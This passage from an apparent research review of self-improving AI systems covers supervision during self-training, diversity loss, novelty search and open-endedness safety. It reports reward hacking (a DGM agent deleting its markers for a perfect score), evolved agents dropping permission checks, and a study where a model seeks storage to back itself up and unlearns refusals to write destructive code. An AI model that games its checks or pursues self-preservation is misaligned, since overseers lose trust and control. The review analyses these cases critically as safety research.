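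A system cannot delete a check that sits outside the part it can edit, as the evaluator does in *Hyperagents*. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a guard that blocked unauthorized actions at execution. The guard worked, but some evolved programs failed to complete permitted work. Such a guard also adds runtime overhead and can enforce only what a rule can detect in an action. It could block an unapproved deletion, but it could hardly enforce general caution, which lies partly in the model's weights.

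ANCHOR adds another language model as an external supervisor during self-training. The supervisor reviews the proposed tasks, the self-training model's plans, reasoning and answers, and the test results. It points out errors and risks without supplying solutions, and the system adds a summary of these comments to the prompt for later steps.

The supervisor helped some models more than others. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained with R-Zero, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 12.8% to 7.9%, and resistance to misleading shortcuts rose from 34.1% to 73.2%. A fixed safety prompt helped less, with figures of 11.2% and 43.9%. For the smallest Absolute Zero model, harmful requests succeeded 22.5% of the time with the supervisor, compared with 24.1% without it and 15.6% before self-training. Average coding and mathematics scores changed by less than two points in either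 direction.

When the supervisor reviewed every phase, each training step took between 1% less and 16% more time. Shi and colleagues found that reviewing 30% to 40% of the phases brought nearly the full benefit, which would reduce the training time. The supervisor and the models it reviewed all came from the Qwen family, so they may share blind spots. ANCHOR also leaves the reward unchanged. If the reward favours dropping a quality, training keeps pushing the model to drop it, and the supervisor has to counteract that push for as long as training continues.

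## Loss of diversity under a single score

Testing agents individually can reveal that one has lost its permission check, but not that the population has lost diversity, because each agent may still do well alone. Diversity matters because every new version starts from an existing one, so a uniform population gives the search fewer starting points.

### Measuring code, ancestry and behaviour

Researchers often compare code by turning each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) scores the diversity of a set of product ideas as 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs. In *MetaShare*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) apply cosine similarity to the changes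 that self-improving agents make to their own code. They embed a short description of each change together with the lines it adds, and group changes that are nearly the same. They also sort changes into six types, including prompt engineering, memory and tool creation.

Diversity of ancestry depends on how evenly the population is divided among lineages. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the lineages' shares, the effective number of lineages is

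N_eff = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

With 100 equal lineages, each squared share is 0.0001, the sum is 0.01, and the effective number is 100. If one lineage holds 99% and another holds 1%, the effective number is 1 / (0.9801 + 0.0001), or about 1.02. A population with one lineage at 50% and fifty others at 1% each has 51 lineages but an effective number of 3.9. Under the two-way tournament described earlier, the effective number for 100 equal lineages falls to 6.2 in five generations and 1.01 in nine.

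The result depends on where the count begins. Every agent in the DGM's archive descends from one starting agent, so counting from the start of the run always gives 1. Counting from a later iteration is more informative. In the SWE-bench run, for example, Zhang and colleagues identify agent 24 as an innovation that many later agents built on.

An agent's behaviour can be recorded as a list with a 1 for each task it solved and a 0 for each task it failed. The cosine similarity of two such lists is the number of tasks both agents solved, divided by the square root of the product of their totals. Two agents that each solve five of ten tasks, four of them in common, have a similarity of 0.8. Two agents that each solve nine of ten and fail on different tasks have a similarity of 0.89, although both pairs disagree on two tasks. Because cosine similarity makes strong agents look more alike, counting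 disagreements is a useful check. Another measure is coverage, the share of tasks that at least one member solves.

These measures can give different results for the same agents. Several DGM agents tried to add the same feature, finer-grained file editing, but their implementations led to very different scores. Agents from separate lineages may also solve the same tasks.

### When convergence does harm

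A population converges when one lineage, or one way of solving the tasks, takes over. Convergence does no harm if the search has already found the best version and the tasks will stay the same. People will use that version anyway, and testing descendants of worse ones only wastes computing time.

A search converges prematurely when it settles on one kind of design before finding the best one. Suppose agent A scores 50 and no change will get it above 55. Agent B scores 45, but 5% of the possible changes to it lead to a design that scores 80. If the system tries 20 changes to B, it has a 64% chance of finding that design (1 − 0.95^20). If A's descendants have already replaced B, the chance is zero. But if no change to B leads to a much better design, those 20 attempts are wasted, and we can't tell from the scores of 50 and 45 which case applies. One response to such misleading scores is novelty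 search, which rewards difference instead of progress.

How much variety helps depends on how common improvements are. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six AI research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. Greedy search, which keeps building on the best result so far, tended to do better when opportunities for improvement were plentiful, and broader search did better when they were rare. Overall, an agent's final performance was significantly associated with fast early convergence and exploration in a consistent direction, but not with the diversity of its solutions.

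Other results favour diversity. The earlier *FML-bench* (2025) found that, among agents using the same language model, those that explored more diversely tended to perform better. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Audran-Reiss and colleagues that the diversity of an agent's ideas predicts its performance on the machine-learning engineering benchmark MLE-bench. These are correlations between agents that also differ in other ways. The 2026 comparison controlled for more of those differences by giving every agent the same code editor and removing extra subsystems. It also gave them a fixed number of steps, which may favour agents that settle quickly.

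Convergence can become harmful if the tasks change. In the earlier experiment with changed permissions, rescoring the archive worked because it still contained correct alternatives to the unsafe programs.

### Causes other than the score

A population can lose diversity even when the score measures exactly what people want. One cause is strong selection. A tournament spreads even a slightly better variant so quickly that the others have little time to improve.

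Small populations also lose lineages by chance. If all members score the same and each new member copies a random one, the probability that two random members belong to different lineages shrinks on average to (1 − 1/N) of its previous value each generation, where N is the population size. This probability halves in about seven generations with 10 members and about 69 with 100. An archive that never deletes anything avoids this loss, although a stored lineage still contributes nothing if the system never picks it as a parent.

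A third cause is the language model that proposes the changes. Even a large archive with gentle selection will fill with similar agents if the model keeps suggesting similar changes. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* compared ways of generating product ideas. An agent that refined its ideas twice to make them bolder scored only 0.575 for diversity, against 0.739 when a person picked the problem and an agent proposed the solution. Giving the model varied personas and functional constraints also helped, but people working without AI produced the most diverse ideas. The "bold" agent's low score suggests that asking a model for originality can lead it to the same idea of what is original.

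Lu and colleagues found a similar tendency in the Meta-Agent Challenge, where coding agents that built other agents consistently converged on a few designs. The new agents sampled several answers in parallel and took a majority vote, varied the prompts so that the votes would differ, ran code, and adjusted their time budgets as they worked. Weaker coding agents often settled on a minimal design and stopped, or spent their remaining attempts fixing small faults in a poor one. Convergence is not necessarily a mistake, since the common designs may simply be good.

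Feedback can strengthen this tendency. If most recent gains came from new prompts and the system shows the model its most successful changes, most of the examples the model sees are prompts, and it is likely to propose more. To counter this, MetaShare, a modified version of the Hyperagents system, first takes at most one success of each type when choosing which to show the model. It also filters out near-duplicates. Periodically, another language model, which isn't given the task, lists types of change that the search has neglected.

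Bhutani and colleagues report a median paper-review score of 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the original Hyperagents system, and their best agent appeared at generation 36 instead of 100. They took the original system's paper-review figures from its published results instead of rerunning it. MetaShare also records failed changes and generates several proposals at once, so the overall gain can't be credited to diversity alone.

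### Runs without an archive

Researchers often cite the DGM's comparison runs as evidence that diversity helps. In the run without an archive, the system always modified the latest version that could still edit code, even if it scored badly. A second run kept the archive but always modified the highest-scoring version.

| DGM run | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
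| No archive, latest working version modified | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, best scorer always modified | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Archive, any agent may be modified | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without an archive, the system gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. One poor change made every later improvement harder because the damaged agent had to repair itself. Only 32.5% of the agents produced on SWE-bench without an archive could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. The share was also 32.5% in a run that kept the archive but had the original agent make every change, so an archive alone was not enough to produce more working agents. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and got a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its 24-point lead over the run without an archive is much larger than the variation between its runs.

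The greedy run helps separate two benefits of an archive, because the system could abandon a bad child and return to the best agent but never deliberately branched from a weaker one. On SWE-bench, this run recovered 16.7 of the 27 points that separate the run without an archive from the full system, and on Polyglot it recovered 16 of the 24. If these runs are typical, roughly two-thirds of the benefit came from being able to return to a good version, and one-third from letting weaker agents have descendants too.

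The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored below their own parents. Zhang and colleagues call such agents stepping stones, meaning versions that make a later advance possible without being the best themselves. These two cases don't show that every good agent had such ancestors, or how many other weak agents led to no advance.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in two other domains, paper review and robot reward design, which the system optimised together. Each method had five runs of 100 iterations. In robot reward design, an agent writes a reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the reward functions had to make the robot walk forward, and in the final test they had to make it raise its torso as high as possible.

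| Median test score (95% interval) | With archive | Without archive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paper review | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.560) |
| Reward design | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) | 0.116 (0.0 to 0.348) |

The intervals for the runs without an archive are wide. On paper review, the median of zero means at least three of the five runs scored zero, while the upper end of the interval suggests that at least one scored much higher. Zhang and colleagues report both differences as statistically significant. If their test paired the five runs, it could reach the 5% level only if it was one-sided and the full system scored higher in every pair.

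The zeros also exaggerate the loss of ability. A run could stay at zero on paper review only because it never fixed the starting agent's answer format. During the search, an agent that failed the short first test in either domain received zero for the remaining tasks in both. A good paper reviewer could therefore receive zero on the remaining review tasks because of a fault in its reward functions.

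Together, the experiments are good evidence for keeping old versions so that the system can return to them. They are weaker evidence for diversity, because removing the archive also removed selection by score, so the latest agent became the next parent even if it was worse than the one before. A direct test of diversity would keep the archive, the selection strength and the number of agents the same, and vary only how differently the stored agents behave.

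### What an agent designer sees

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) measured behaviour directly in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*. They had the language model GPT-4o repeatedly design agents that ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. The designer stayed fixed, as in the DGM run where the original agent made every change. GPT-4o started with a library of seven human-made designs, including majority voting and a debate between several copies of the model.

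The experiment varied which earlier agents the model was given before it wrote the next one: all of them, only the original seven, or the seven best so far. The agents answered questions from four datasets covering reading comprehension, mathematics in several languages, general knowledge and graduate-level science. Each figure below is an average over the four datasets and three runs.

| Designs shown | Best agent's score on new questions | Average score of the best 15 agents in training | Coverage of training questions |
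| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every earlier agent | 52.2 | 44.0 | 94.2% |
| Original seven only | 55.9 | 51.2 | 95.9% |
| Seven best so far | 55.2 | 53.1 | 94.4% |

The best original design scored 49.0 on new questions. Showing the designer every earlier agent produced a smaller gain than showing it only the original designs. The difference was largest in mathematics, where the best agent scored 41.2 with the full history and 51.8 with only the original designs. More information about past attempts didn't help by itself, and it may have distracted the designer.

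El and colleagues found that the designed agents often behaved alike, especially when the designer saw only the seven best designs. This rule raised the agents' average quality but reduced their diversity. When the designer saw only the original seven designs, the agents were slightly less similar and together covered the most questions. The best single agent performed almost equally well on new questions under both rules, so the narrower population had no clear advantage there.

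Agents designed with the full history were the least similar to one another but had the lowest coverage. Cosine similarity makes weak agents look different from one another, which may partly explain this result, although a check based on disagreements showed similar trends. Agents that fail on different questions increase measured diversity without adding anything useful.

The coverage figures that El and colleagues report also don't show how much a team of these agents would gain from its members' different skills, because guessing and repeated attempts can raise coverage too. Fifteen agents that guess at random among four answers would cover 98.7% of multiple-choice questions. Even where guessing rarely works, a model will solve more questions with many attempts at each than with one. To use such a team, someone would still need a way to tell which agent's answer is right.

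### Models trained on their own scored answers

When a system changes its weights, a single score can narrow the range of answers one model gives. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. People usually run this training, but self-evolving systems such as Absolute Zero use it too.

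Researchers study the narrowing with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves problem A in 50% of attempts and problem B in 10%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Average over both problems | Before training | After training |
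| --- | --- | --- |
| pass@1 | 30% | 45% |
| pass@10 | 83% | 50% |

Training makes the model more useful to someone who wants one answer, but less useful to someone who can check ten. A right-or-wrong reward does not prevent this. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model that always gives the same correct answer gets the same reward as one that gives many different correct answers.

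*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models, the same models before this training. In mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell steadily.

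Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On one benchmark, the base model had solved 25 such problems, at least 24 of them by valid reasoning. The researchers also tested whether the trained model had simply become too predictable. When they increased the randomness of its answers to match the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. Six training algorithms gave similar results.

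Yue and colleagues conclude that this training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, widened the range of problems solved. A system that learns only from its own answers cannot use that method, so it depends more on preserving its original range.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, confirm the decline but dispute this conclusion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through the training problems, with eight attempts per problem. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, 64.3% of the training weight went to problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts,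 up from 16.0%.

They argue that most of this training could not have increased pass@256, because a problem with a success rate of one in eight already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. Further practice on it can only concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often. The argument is slightly too strong, because one success in eight attempts can be luck. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% has about a 4% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 72%.

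When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Even ordinary training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, though more problems were lost than gained. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even as the model learns to solve new ones, and the choice of training problems affects whether the range narrows.

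Pass@k also doesn't show how a model lost a solution. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) distinguishes a model that never starts on a valid kind of solution from one that starts but makes a mistake along the way. Practice carrying out the steps could help with mistakes, but the reward can't reinforce a solution the model never starts.

Training for a different purpose can even broaden what a model produces. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas. A measure of how evenly its ideas covered seven research paradigms rose from 0.738 to 0.943, equivalent to about 1.4 more paradigms. Part of this gain came from randomly swapping the model's actions early in training, as the measure was 0.099 lower without the swaps.

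Other remedies are meant to preserve the base model's range of answers. A common method penalises the trained model for departing from the base model. The usual form of this penalty averages over the trained model's own answers, so any kind of answer the model stops giving drops out of the average. In the one setting where Yue and colleagues tried such a penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) instead proposes averaging over the base model's answers, so that abandoning any of them raises the penalty.

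*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) describes a method that stores varied correct solutions from the base model and reuses them during training. On six mathematics benchmarks, the method balanced accuracy and diversity well compared with other methods and reduced the forgetting of correct solutions. The store holds only solutions that the base model found and the checker accepted, so replay protects existing variety but does not add new kinds of solution.

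## Selecting for novelty or mere survival instead of progress

An archive of old solutions protects variety in a search that still rewards progress. Some researchers remove progress from the selection criterion and keep versions that behave in a new way, are the best of their kind, or pass a minimum test.

### Why a score for progress can mislead

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the classic argument for doing this:

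1. A search reaches an ambitious goal through intermediate designs, or stepping stones.
2. Stepping stones often score badly, because the score measures closeness to the goal and they need not be close to it.
3. A search that keeps whatever scores highest can therefore discard the stepping stones and end up in a dead end.

Steps that look like progress toward a goal don't always help reach it. One example is the finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls their fingers apart. To escape, they first have to push their fingers together, which looks like a step backwards. Another example is a two-legged robot that is supposed to learn to walk. A score for distance may reward the robot that falls the farthest, but falling farther probably doesn't lead to walking.

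The argument depends mainly on its second premise, an empirical claim that may hold for some goals and not others. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score won't reach the goal in a reasonable time. A deceptive score therefore misleads by definition, and the dispute is about how common such scores are. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they hypothesize that most ambitious objectives are deceptive.

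### The maze experiment

Their main test used a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered it, using six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the direction of the goal. An algorithm called NEAT evolved the network, starting with simple networks and gradually adding parts. Under the ordinary rule, a robot's score was

f = b − d

where d is the distance between its final position and the goal, and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. Under the novelty rule, a robot scored well if it finished far from where other robots had finished. All other settings were the same.

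Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal. In the hard maze, the route to the goal also led through areas with much lower scores. In a third set of runs, every robot received a random score.

| What selection rewarded | Medium maze, successful runs out of 40 | Hard maze, successful runs out of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 | 4 |

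In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with 56,000 for the closeness score. In the hard maze, the closeness score was no more useful than random numbers.

*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports a similar pattern in a still more misleading maze. The closeness score never succeeded in 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 48. A related method, which rewards behaviour that differs from predictions based on earlier generations, succeeded in 67. These experiments show how badly a misleading score can perform, but they don't measure how often real scores mislead, because researchers designed all the mazes to mislead.

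### Three rules and a small grid

**Novelty search** describes each candidate's behaviour as a list of numbers, such as its final position. It then finds the k nearest behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier novel ones. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from them:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ distance(x, neighbour i)

The most novel candidates reproduce. Candidates whose novelty exceeds a threshold also enter the archive, so later candidates get little credit for repeating them. Suppose k is 2 and earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres has a novelty of 0.5, and one that stops at 9 metres has a novelty of 6.5. The second robot is more likely to reproduce even if the goal is at 2.6 metres.

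**MAP-Elites** still selects solutions by score, but each competes only with solutions that behave similarly. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced the method, which looks for the best solution at each point in a space of features that the user defines. In the usual version, the user divides that space into a grid. The algorithm alters a stored solution, tests the result and finds the cell that matches its behaviour. It stores the new solution there if the cell is empty or if the new solution outscores the existing one.

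For example, a grid might sort coding agents by whether they ask before deleting files and whether they make fewer than ten model calls per task, which gives four cells. Six agents arrive one at a time.

| Agent | Asks first | Model calls | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | 3 | 40 | Enters an empty cell |
| B | No | 4 | 45 | Enters an empty cell |
| C | No | 20 | 60 | Enters an empty cell |
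| D | Yes | 3 | 38 | Discarded, because A scores higher |
| E | No | 5 | 52 | Replaces B |
| F | Yes | 18 | 30 | Enters an empty cell |

The grid keeps A, C, E and F. A rule that kept the four highest scores would keep A, B, C and E, and would drop A as soon as a new agent scored above 40. Under MAP-Elites, an agent that asks for permission competes only with others that ask, so the permission check survives even if it lowers the score. But someone has to think of including that feature in the grid, and people could still deploy C because it has the highest score.

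Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) point out in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that a grid also needs many evaluations. With ten divisions per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. One of the DGM's SWE-bench runs took about two weeks to produce 80 agents, too few to fill even the 100-cell grid. Vassiliades and Mouret propose a way to reduce the number of evaluations, based on the idea that the best solutions in different cells probably share much of their underlying code.

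**A minimal criterion** lets every version that passes a threshold reproduce, without ranking those that pass. With a threshold of 35, agents A to E qualify and F doesn't, and C has no advantage over D. The DGM's requirement that a child can still edit code works this way, although the benchmark score then affects which of the survivors become parents. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Soros and Stanley proposed in 2014 that open-ended evolution requires such a criterion and must also keep creating new ways to meet it. If there were only one way to pass a fixed threshold, selection would soon stop encouraging anything new.

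### What a person still has to choose

These methods still have a meta-objective, even though they have no fixed target, or at least no single winner, because someone has to choose the behaviour measure, the grid or the threshold. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the novelty measure biases the search. In their maze, the task was to finish in a particular place, and they compared robots by where they finished. When they instead compared robots only by distance from the goal, novelty search treated robots at the same distance on opposite sides of the goal as identical, and it solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39.

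A search can also satisfy these criteria by producing worthless differences. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could keep finding new places to stop in the empty space outside without learning to steer through the maze. Novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and search using the closeness score succeeded in 2. In the grid above, an agent could claim an empty cell by making 20 pointless model calls. A better agent may replace it later, but novelty search has no such correction because it doesn't compare quality.

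Thresholds are open to reward hacking too, since an agent can pass by exploiting a flaw in the test. But scoring above the threshold brings no further advantage. Under a threshold, the DGM agent that deleted its markers and scored a perfect 2.0 would have had no advantage over an agent that passed without cheating.

Defenders of novelty search can reply that these choices constrain a search much less than a target does, and the maze experiments partly support them. Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into squares and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. Across 24 grid sizes with 40 runs each, only four of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. With just 16 squares, the search took about three times as long as usual but still worked. Recording 200 positions along each robot's path, instead of only the last, made no significant difference.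 These measures would also work if the goal were moved, whereas the closeness score would have to change.

So the designer doesn't need to know the route, or even the destination, but still needs to know what kind of difference matters. All these measures recorded the robot's location, and a measure of how often it turned might have been useless. Someone also has to recognise success. Lehman and Stanley checked every robot against the goal to know when to stop, and a company with a hundred novel agents would need a criterion other than novelty to decide which one to use.

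### Letting a model judge what is interesting

Nobody has found a formula that reliably separates worthwhile novelty from worthless difference. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) leaves that judgement to a language model, on the grounds that it has learned what people find interesting from the text they write. The system chooses practice tasks for an agent in a simulated world. It first gives more weight to tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. The language model then labels other tasks as interesting or boring, given what the agent already does well, and the system multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001.

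One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers counted 15 of its tasks as interesting, then added 90 boring variations, such as collecting more pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely difficult tasks. If the interesting and boring tasks started with equal weights, the boring ones would take up 86% of practice on these 105 tasks (90/105). With perfect labels from the model, that share would fall to 0.6%. Zhang and colleagues report that OMNI did better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone, in Crafter and two other environments.

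The researchers had decided in advance which Crafter tasks were interesting, and the boring ones were obvious repeats. The result shows that a language model can help an agent avoid wasting time on such repeats, but it gives little evidence about harder judgements, such as which of two unfamiliar research directions is more promising.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the method to tasks that a model invents and writes as code. The archive is too long for the model to read in full, so the system compares each new task with the most similar stored ones. A model then judges whether the new task is, for example, novel, surprising or worthwhile. This second check can catch repeats that the task-writing model missed, but it is less likely to catch a bias that both models share.

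A model's taste comes from the people who wrote its training text, the people who tuned it, and the researchers who wrote the prompt. In OMNI, the researchers asked for "as many interestingly different skills as possible" and included examples of good choices. People who publish little probably have little influence on the result. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) warn that such models may favour work that is new but uninformative, misleading or repetitive. The product-idea experiment described earlier gives some reason for concern, because asking a model to be bolder made its ideas less varied.

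### Survival as the only criterion

Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, try to train a model without any judge of quality. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model access to a network of simulated Linux computers and had it look for storage space, which it could in principle use for backups of itself. The model explored, listed strategies and wrote code to carry one out, and it could try to repair code that failed. For training, the researchers kept only the records of attempts that gained space. After collecting 4,500 rows of data, they trained a new version and repeated the process.

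Three lineages, named Terese, Miri and Katalin, started from identical models. Up to the fifth version, each lineage trained on all its earlier data. The table shows the average share of available space that each version freed in three separate test runs.

| Lineage | Training data from version 6 onwards | Version 1 | Version 5 | Version 10 | Version 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terese | All earlier rounds | 3.1% | 12.8% | 17.1% | 16.6% |
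| Miri | The three latest rounds | 3.4% | 6.2% | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| Katalin | Three rounds chosen for high performance | 4.3% | 8.9% | 11.6% | 5.7% |

All three lineages improved at first, and some of the skill carried over to Windows systems. Dodgson and colleagues present Miri as the main result because it improved without an ever-growing store of data. They say the design supports indefinite improvement, but in the test runs Miri reached 8.7% at version 8 and gained almost nothing by version 13. The comparison between lineages is also weak. At version 5 all three had followed the same procedure, yet Terese freed twice as much space as Miri, so chance alone can produce large gaps.

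Katalin collapsed at version 12 and was no better at version 13. Dodgson and colleagues take the second bad result as a sign of continuing divergence, which they attribute to training on peak performances that didn't fit together. But both versions were trained from the original model on data from the same three rounds, so version 13 was close to a repeat of version 12. The paper is also inconsistent about how Katalin's data was chosen. In one place the criterion is the share of code that ran, in another it is the space freed, and the rounds listed don't fully match either criterion.

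In the data-gathering runs, Terese's code never worked on the first attempt from version 6 onwards, and neither did Katalin's, although most code blocks ran eventually. Dodgson and colleagues suggest that the models learned to fail on purpose because error messages are informative. A simpler explanation is that training may have taught the models to copy runs with errors because those runs contributed more examples. A run without errors produced three rows of training data, and each repair added another. When an attempt gained space, every exchange that contributed to it received equal credit, which would include the failed code. If this explanation is right, the habit spread because of how the researchers counted rows, not because it helped anything survive.

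The models also narrowed their range of strategies, merging or abandoning far more than they added. On HumanEval, a general coding test, the share of problems solved within four attempts fell from 85.4% for the original model to between 79.9% and 82.3% for the final versions.

According to the paper, selection through survival makes it impossible to optimise a proxy, and reward hacking undermines itself. The experiment doesn't test this, and its design gives reasons to doubt the claim. Free space is itself a proxy for survival, and the system prompt included an instruction to look for it. The model's survival was never at stake, because the researchers' program stored the data and trained the next version. When a model damaged the simulated network too badly to continue, the program supplied a new network.

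Keeping only attempts that gain space is also equivalent to giving a reward of 1 or 0. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) makes a related point about survival itself. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances of surviving each step, the chance of surviving all of them is their product. The logarithm of a product is a sum:

log(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T

A reward of log p at each step therefore ranks fixed courses of action in order of their chances of survival. When those chances depend on random events, the expected total reward is a lower bound on the logarithm of the overall chance of survival.

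A survival rule also depends on how someone defines death. In *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a program playing an adapted version of Pong died when the ball got past its paddle. The paper reports that programs in such survival environments sometimes avoided death by exploiting flaws in the design. Even without such a flaw, a survival rule can reward harm. For example, deleting files that someone needs frees up space. Dodgson and colleagues deliberately watched how long the model would take to unlearn its refusal to write potentially destructive code.

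### Creativity and control

Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI will need open-endedness anyway, because it would have to discover things people don't know, and training on a fixed collection of human data is unlikely to be enough. Their definition of open-endedness has two conditions. Let ℓ(t, T) be an observer's expected error in predicting the system's product number T after seeing the first t products.

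- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** seeing more products makes a later one easier to predict, so ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

A screen of random noise fails the first condition once the observer has learned its pattern. The definition allows a system to have an objective. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, which was trained to win at Go, as open-ended because it kept producing strategies that surprised experts and taught them something. Their argument therefore supports building systems that keep making discoveries, but it doesn't show that novelty should replace a score.

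Sheth and colleagues adopt this definition and warn that, because some later product is always harder to predict, a safety check today can't guarantee that everything the system makes will be safe. They also claim that open-ended systems have no fixed objective. AlphaGo is a counterexample, but the warning doesn't depend on that claim.

Learnability helps an observer who keeps watching, but perhaps not enough. Suppose an observer who has seen t products predicts product T with error ℓ(t, T) = T − t/2, which meets both conditions. The error for the next product is 6 after 10 products and 51 after 100. Continued monitoring still beats a single check, but the observer's predictions of the next product keep getting worse. An unpredictable product isn't necessarily harmful, so the definition alone doesn't show how dangerous such a system is.

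Sheth and colleagues also describe a trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. This is plausible for a system that already makes the best use of its resources, but it is too strong as a general rule, because a quicker and more accurate safety test could improve speed and safety without reducing novelty.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) attributes the difficulty to the designer's indirect influence. It distinguishes what the designer wants, the pressure that drives the search, and the goals of the agents the search produces. In ordinary optimisation, the pressure is usually a direct translation of what the designer wants, but in open-ended search it is often a guess about which conditions will lead to good results. The designer's role is therefore more like regulating an economy than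 designing a product.

Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution, which selected for survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control and care about art and justice. They regard this gap between the selection criterion and its result as the source of nearly everything of moral worth, and suggest that designers may sometimes want agents to develop goals beyond the ones they were selected for. But people judge the result of evolution by human values. A designer who had wanted only reproduction would see birth control as a failure, and AI agents that develop new goals may not move towards anything their designers value.

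Ecoffet and colleagues give mixed evidence on control. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The researchers make few confident recommendations and propose experiments instead. One is to copy a search partway through, continue the copies with different random numbers and see how far they diverge. Another is to have novelty search find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

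Sheth and colleagues similarly suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour known to be safe. Both proposals combine a search for novelty with a pass-or-fail limit. Lehman and Stanley's argument implies that such a limit could prevent some discoveries, because some stepping stones may lie outside it. Neither proposal includes a measurement of how many would be lost.

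## Objectives that are themselves evolved

Novelty search and survival thresholds change what a search rewards, but people write the rule before the run and it stays fixed. Other systems search for objectives as well as solutions, so they need a further criterion for deciding which objectives to keep. The regress argument described earlier implies that this criterion comes from outside the run, but not that the objectives it selects are good.

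### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the reward an agent learns from and the measure of how well it has done. They call the measure fitness, by analogy with reproductive success. An animal doesn't learn by counting its descendants. It learns from hunger, thirst and curiosity, which evolution favoured because they tended to lead to descendants. The optimal reward problem is to find the inner reward whose learner achieves the highest fitness:

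r* = the r in R that maximises E[ F(h) ]

R is the set of candidate rewards, h is the life history of an agent that learns from reward r, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The expectation E averages over the environments the agent might face and chance events within each.

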